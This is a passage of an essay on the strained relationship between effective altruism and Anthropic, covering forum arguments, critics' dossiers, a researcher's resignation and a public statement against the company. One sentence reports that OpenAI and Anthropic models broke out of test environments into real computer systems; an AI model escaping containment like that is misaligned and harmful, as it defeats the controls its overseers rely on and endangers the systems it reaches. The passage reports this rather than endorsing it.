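It is less clear that evasiveness about EA predicted how the company later behaved. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in February 2026, Karnofsky published a very long explanation and argued with his critics in the comments. He was much more candid about that decision than Daniela Amodei had been with Wired about EA.

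### What Anthropic owes the movement

Some effective altruists were less concerned with whether Anthropic was being honest than with whether it gave EA credit. One described EA's donors, conferences and pool of committed people as a commons, which anyone can use and nobody is obliged to maintain. They argued that when companies hire and raise money from the commons without admitting it, donors can't tell how useful it was and so give it too little. They sympathised with people who avoid labels, especially around a hostile journalist, but hoped Anthropic's leaders would say somewhere what they had got out of EA. A related complaint was that every respectable person who drops the label to protect themselves makes it a little worse for the people who keep it.

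Another commenter thought Anthropic was giving back a great deal, because its early investors had made huge paper profits, its founders had pledged most of their shares, and it published research on alignment and on how its models work. The commenter also argued that hiring people from EA did not count as taking from it if they believed the job was the best thing they could do for the world. The person who had complained about the commons agreed that Anthropic contributed something and offered to reword the complaint.

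Those hires are a gift only if Anthropic's work does more good than harm, and the movement disagrees about whether it does. A donation also doesn't replace an acknowledgement, because a donor deciding whether to pay for next year's conference needs to know what the last one achieved. The Anthropic employee accepted part of this. The employee thought that EA had probably helped the company overall and that it would be better if Anthropic said so, though much of the strongest opposition to the company also came from effective altruists.

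One participant didn't much care what the Amodeis told reporters and thought the money mattered far more. This person guessed that effective altruists' shares in Anthropic might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion, or more, and wanted the movement to focus on how the shareholders would use that wealth. The guess now looks low, since staff pledges and the company's match came to about $70 billion by late November 2026, although nobody knows how much of that belongs to effective altruists.

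In a separate comment thread, another effective altruist argued that distance was good for both Anthropic and EA. Bankman-Fried had talked about EA constantly because it was good for FTX's image, the commenter wrote, and several people in the movement had privately worried about what would happen if he got into trouble. Anthropic was instead distancing itself from EA, and if it ever had a scandal, effective altruists would be glad that EA had not been part of its brand. The commenter had mixed feelings about the Wired quotations and did not want anyone to lie, but felt fairly comfortable with the general approach.

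The reply was that Anthropic could keep its distance from EA, but that pretending not to know the movement makes the speaker "look shifty" and makes EA look toxic. On this view, Anthropic could have said that it overlapped with the movement and liked much of the philosophy but did not take its direction from it, and the person who had defended keeping a distance agreed.

So the two sides disagreed less than the tone of their argument suggests. But Anthropic's distance from effective altruism protects the movement only if outsiders believe the distance is real, and by the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the two together. A scandal at Anthropic would now probably hurt EA whatever the company's leaders had said.

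A few critics wanted EA to distance itself from Anthropic. They thought EA conferences should stop welcoming the company and 80,000 Hours should stop listing its jobs. (According to one correction, the job board already listed only Anthropic roles with at least a vague connection to safety.) Somebody objected that EA has no central authority to make such a decision, which is true, but the people who run each conference and job board can decide for themselves.

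### The argument about the wedding page

One commenter quoted Daniela Amodei's 2017 wedding website, where the couple described themselves as excited about EA, as evidence that she knew a great deal about it.

Some people who accepted the point disliked the method. One thought that most people would find it "a bit weird and obsessive and mean" to use someone's wedding page to challenge her company's public relations. Another, who had tried to recruit leaders for EA organisations, said that a fair number of candidates had declined because they did not want people on the forum criticising their personal lives. This person added that many of the available candidates were shy and awkward, so requiring a thick skin ruled out a lot of good ones.

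Others countered that the criticism was of what Amodei had told a journalist, not of her marriage, and that the wedding page happened to contradict the impression she gave. They added that the page was a poor example of a private communication, since a few hundred guests would have read it and the couple had not restricted access. One commenter thought that the more power a person has, the weaker their claim to privacy on matters of real public interest, and that few people have more power than the head of a leading AI company.

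The most extreme position was that the public has a right to know practically every fact about the lives of the people building superintelligence. That would include their health and their children, which don't help anyone judge whether a model is safe. The narrower argument for citing Daniela Amodei's line is sound, because Wired had asked about EA and she had chosen to publish a line about it. But the critics hardly needed the line. Speaking publicly as an Anthropic executive on a 2022 podcast, she had already shown that she knew her brother had been an early follower of GiveWell.

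### Critics of Anthropic's conduct

Many rationalists and AI safety campaigners cared less about the EA label than about whether Anthropic was making a catastrophe more likely. Some worried that the company's links to EA stopped people from asking that question. One participant in an early forum thread, *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, noticed that newcomers to AI safety seemed to have "positive feelings about Anthropic by default because of its association with EA". If so, Anthropic had gained unearned trust from the ties that its leaders later played down.

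In 2025 a critic posted a long history of Anthropic's founders on both communities' forums, calling the founders "moderate accelerationists". According to this history, which draws heavily on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on 10,000 of the most powerful chips at once, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some of his colleagues preferred to go more gradually. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish, four of Anthropic's seven future founders, helped publish a paper on scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data, more computing power and greater size. The critic thought that people who wanted time for safety research should not have told their competitors how to speed up.

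The critic went through the reasons Amodei's circle had for this. One was that somebody else would soon have built such models anyway. The critic replied that Google, which had invented the underlying technology, did not invest on that scale until ChatGPT appeared, and neither did companies in China.

Amodei had also hoped to get ahead, withhold the model, and use the lead to make it safe. But OpenAI soon began selling access to GPT-3, and other labs took notice.

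The third reason was "hardware overhang". If AI researchers go slowly while chips keep improving, a later group could suddenly use the spare computing power to leap ahead, which might be more dangerous than steady progress. Paul Christiano thought this effect outweighed all the extra safety work a slower pace would have allowed. The critic answered that buying more chips encourages manufacturers to make more, and that anyone in a race could use the same excuse.

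In the comments, one defender conceded that GPT-3 had sped up AI development without directly benefiting safety, but still thought the world was better off when companies that took the danger seriously led the field, and that earlier releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4 were better. Others disliked the word "accelerationist", which usually means somebody who wants AI as fast as possible. The critic explained that the word described the founders' actions, not their goals.

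In another exchange, one of Anthropic's first investors rejected the idea that the company had needed money from people worried about AI. The investor said the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, but did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early plans. The investor acknowledged that the names of sympathetic backers may have helped with recruiting.

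The history is useful as a one-sided critique, which is how its author presented it. Its claim that the founders made a product like ChatGPT arrive several years earlier can't be verified, but it is plausible because the rush of investment came after OpenAI's models. Its treatment of safety research is the weakest part. The author left out the details on the grounds that none of the research was groundbreaking enough to justify the speed-up, but readers need those details to judge that conclusion.

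### An appeal to the staff

Late in 2025 another critic published a long dossier, addressed largely to Anthropic's employees, which concluded that the company was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. The critic thought that the staff had a strong culture with "broadly EA views and values", that the leaders therefore had to appear to share those values to keep their employees, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether they really did. The dossier presented the EA-leaning staff as people the leadership might be misleading, whereas the Trump adviser's memo later described EA as the force controlling the company.

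Its most damaging section is about a promise that Anthropic may have made. After talking to Dario Amodei, Dustin Moskovitz believed the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. A pseudonymous writer well known to rationalists had spoken to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build powerful models for research but release only "second-best" ones. The critic reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had the same impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. When a rationalist asked some employees about this at a party, they said it had never been an explicit commitment.

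Perhaps the listeners heard what they wanted to hear, or Amodei was careless, or he changed his mind and didn't say so. He may also have been vague on purpose, to reassure people whose support he needed. Three people came away with much the same impression, which makes a simple misunderstanding less likely. However, nobody has produced a written promise. In 2023 Anthropic wrote something weaker, only that it did not wish to speed up progress and had held back the first Claude for a while.

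The critic also cited Anthropic's statement that it would act as if alignment might prove extremely hard until it had good evidence otherwise. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. The critic could find no description of what evidence would lead the company to conclude that the problem was too hard and raise the alarm. The critic accused Anthropic of trying to weaken safety bills in California and New York, and of putting secret clauses into severance agreements to stop former staff from criticising it.

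The critic's evidence varies a lot in quality. Some comes from public documents that anyone can compare, and some from unnamed people. The critic acknowledged that at least one claim, about Anthropic's motives for backing export rules, had not been confirmed by several independent sources. Employees were invited to write down in advance what would make them leave, which is good advice for anyone at an AI company, whether or not the accusations are true.

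Defenders found this picture implausible. One pointed out that Anthropic was full of the kind of people who had quit OpenAI over such behaviour, so it would be a terrible place to run a deception. This person also thought outsiders underestimate how much the head of an AI company has to handle at once, and how easily an honest one can neglect some of it. They thought it would be more useful to ask which parts of the company do their jobs well and what could be fixed. The critic replied that a system can contain many good parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole.

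The defender's argument implies that staff would speak up if things went badly wrong. Less than a year later, one of them did.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems.

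Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, according to Stanciuc, but he did not call it a sham. He believed that researchers could see the danger and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision on their own.

Coxon seems to have given up money for his opinion. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested in November, the month Anthropic went public. That does not make him right about the risk, but it is hard to explain as a publicity stunt.

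Two current employees publicly agreed with him. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. In the same exchange, which Stanciuc quotes, he added that the company was doing what it could but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

The two men agreed about the danger but reached opposite conclusions about where to work. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone involved fears that stopping alone would give the lead to someone less worried. Hubinger's reply also makes the dossier's question more pressing. If the person responsible for alignment research says there is no plan, it is fair to ask what Anthropic would count as evidence that the problem is too hard.

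The resignation and Fortune's report of it were unrelated to the EA label. Coxon also accused OpenAI, and Anthropic's leaders would not have answered his accusations by publicly embracing effective altruism.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and has lobbied for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

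Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes its signers as a "rare coalition". They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US. Both want AI companies to stop. Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, wants AI to advance as fast as possible, a position he calls "effective accelerationism" as a joke on effective altruism. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that Verdon signed alongside Nobel and Turing prizewinners. Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against effective altruism, rationalism and several related movements, also signed.

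The signers' views differ too much for them all to mean the same thing by the statement. Soares presumably thinks Anthropic is too reckless, while an accelerationist is more likely to resent its support for regulation. Some signers also have businesses in the same industry, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs River AI. The statement shows that Anthropic had annoyed many kinds of people, but not what effective altruists or rationalists as a group thought of the company.

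None of the prominent signatories listed on the website gives an affiliation with the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell, 80,000 Hours or Coefficient Giving. Staff at these organizations may have disagreed with the statement or not wanted to join a list with Torres on it. They may also have wanted to avoid offending the many Anthropic employees about to become donors. Their absence fits each of these explanations equally well.

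Some of the charges are stronger than others. "Quietly" poorly describes the February 2026 revision of the safety policy, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length, though critics had made the same complaint about smaller, earlier changes. The charge of racing is much stronger, because Anthropic builds frontier models while warning about their risks. On lobbying, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, examined a leaked bill the company had drafted. He found it stronger than the main alternative in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

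On 19 November more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and called for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. Coxon spoke to them. The same day, at the Nasdaq in New York, Daniela Amodei joked that some might call the company "weird", and stressed its "safety-first" culture.

Nolan describes the protest as part of a bitter split between Anthropic and a field that had counted it as an ally for most of the company's history. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now helps set safety benchmarks for AI companies, told her that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He said many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

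That could be true even if Anthropic behaves no worse than its rivals. If the first company to build superintelligence is the one most likely to cause a disaster, then the leading company will top the list, however careful it is. Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to show that AI could be built carefully and still succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision.

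### People who still defend the company

The split was only partial. Hubinger kept his job at Anthropic after agreeing with Coxon, and Carlsmith had joined ten months earlier with similar fears. Both worked there because they thought the danger was real and that someone who understood it should work at the company.

Mowshowitz, who writes one of the most widely read newsletters among rationalists, calls Anthropic "a frustrating company". He credits it with taking bold stands that required real sacrifice and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a company can be the best available option and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

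He traces the disagreement to how hard people think it is to make advanced AI safe. If that mostly takes care, competence and good intentions, Anthropic has a fair chance, although some of its operations need fixing. If it takes something nobody has discovered yet, being more careful than OpenAI won't be enough. This explains much of the quarrel, because two people can agree on every fact about the safety policy, the lobbying and the listing and still disagree about Anthropic if one of them expects alignment to be much harder.

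Disagreement about how hard alignment is does not explain all of the criticism. Some critics object to broken promises, and even someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy can object if the company misled its early backers.

### A movement in the spotlight

Around the time of the listing, some forum members shifted their attention from Anthropic's honesty to their own independence. One was shocked that people had mainly discussed how quickly to spend the new donations and had said so little about the conflict of interest the donations would create. This person thought too many effective altruists shared houses and went to parties with AI company staff, and that people there were more often excited about a clever new paper than frightened.

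The leaders of EA organisations were more cheerful. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the attacks of 2026 as a reason to be more open, because "people are curious to learn about us now". He told AFP, in the report carried by eNCA, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that effective altruists could better explain how they handle hard questions and trade-offs.

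Robinson had been working on this before the White House took an interest. In 2025 his organisation said it wanted to build up effective altruism as a brand. During the same period, Robinson was one of Anthropic's trustees and the company's president was calling the term outdated. In the remarks eNCA quotes, he does not mention Anthropic or its leaders' reluctance to be associated with his movement.

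A better explanation of effective altruism would help answer some of the attacks. Most people who hear the claim that effective altruists prefer shrimp to families have probably never heard the argument about shrimp farming. Explanation would do less to answer critics like Elizabeth Scharpf or the signers of the November statement, who mostly object to what powerful people do in the name of the greater good.

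Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP it was a good thing that EA has no leader, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". He thought the movement was attracting attention because it had grown large enough to influence the world. His organisation has hired a video maker to tell more of that story on a YouTube channel about everything in effective altruism except AI.
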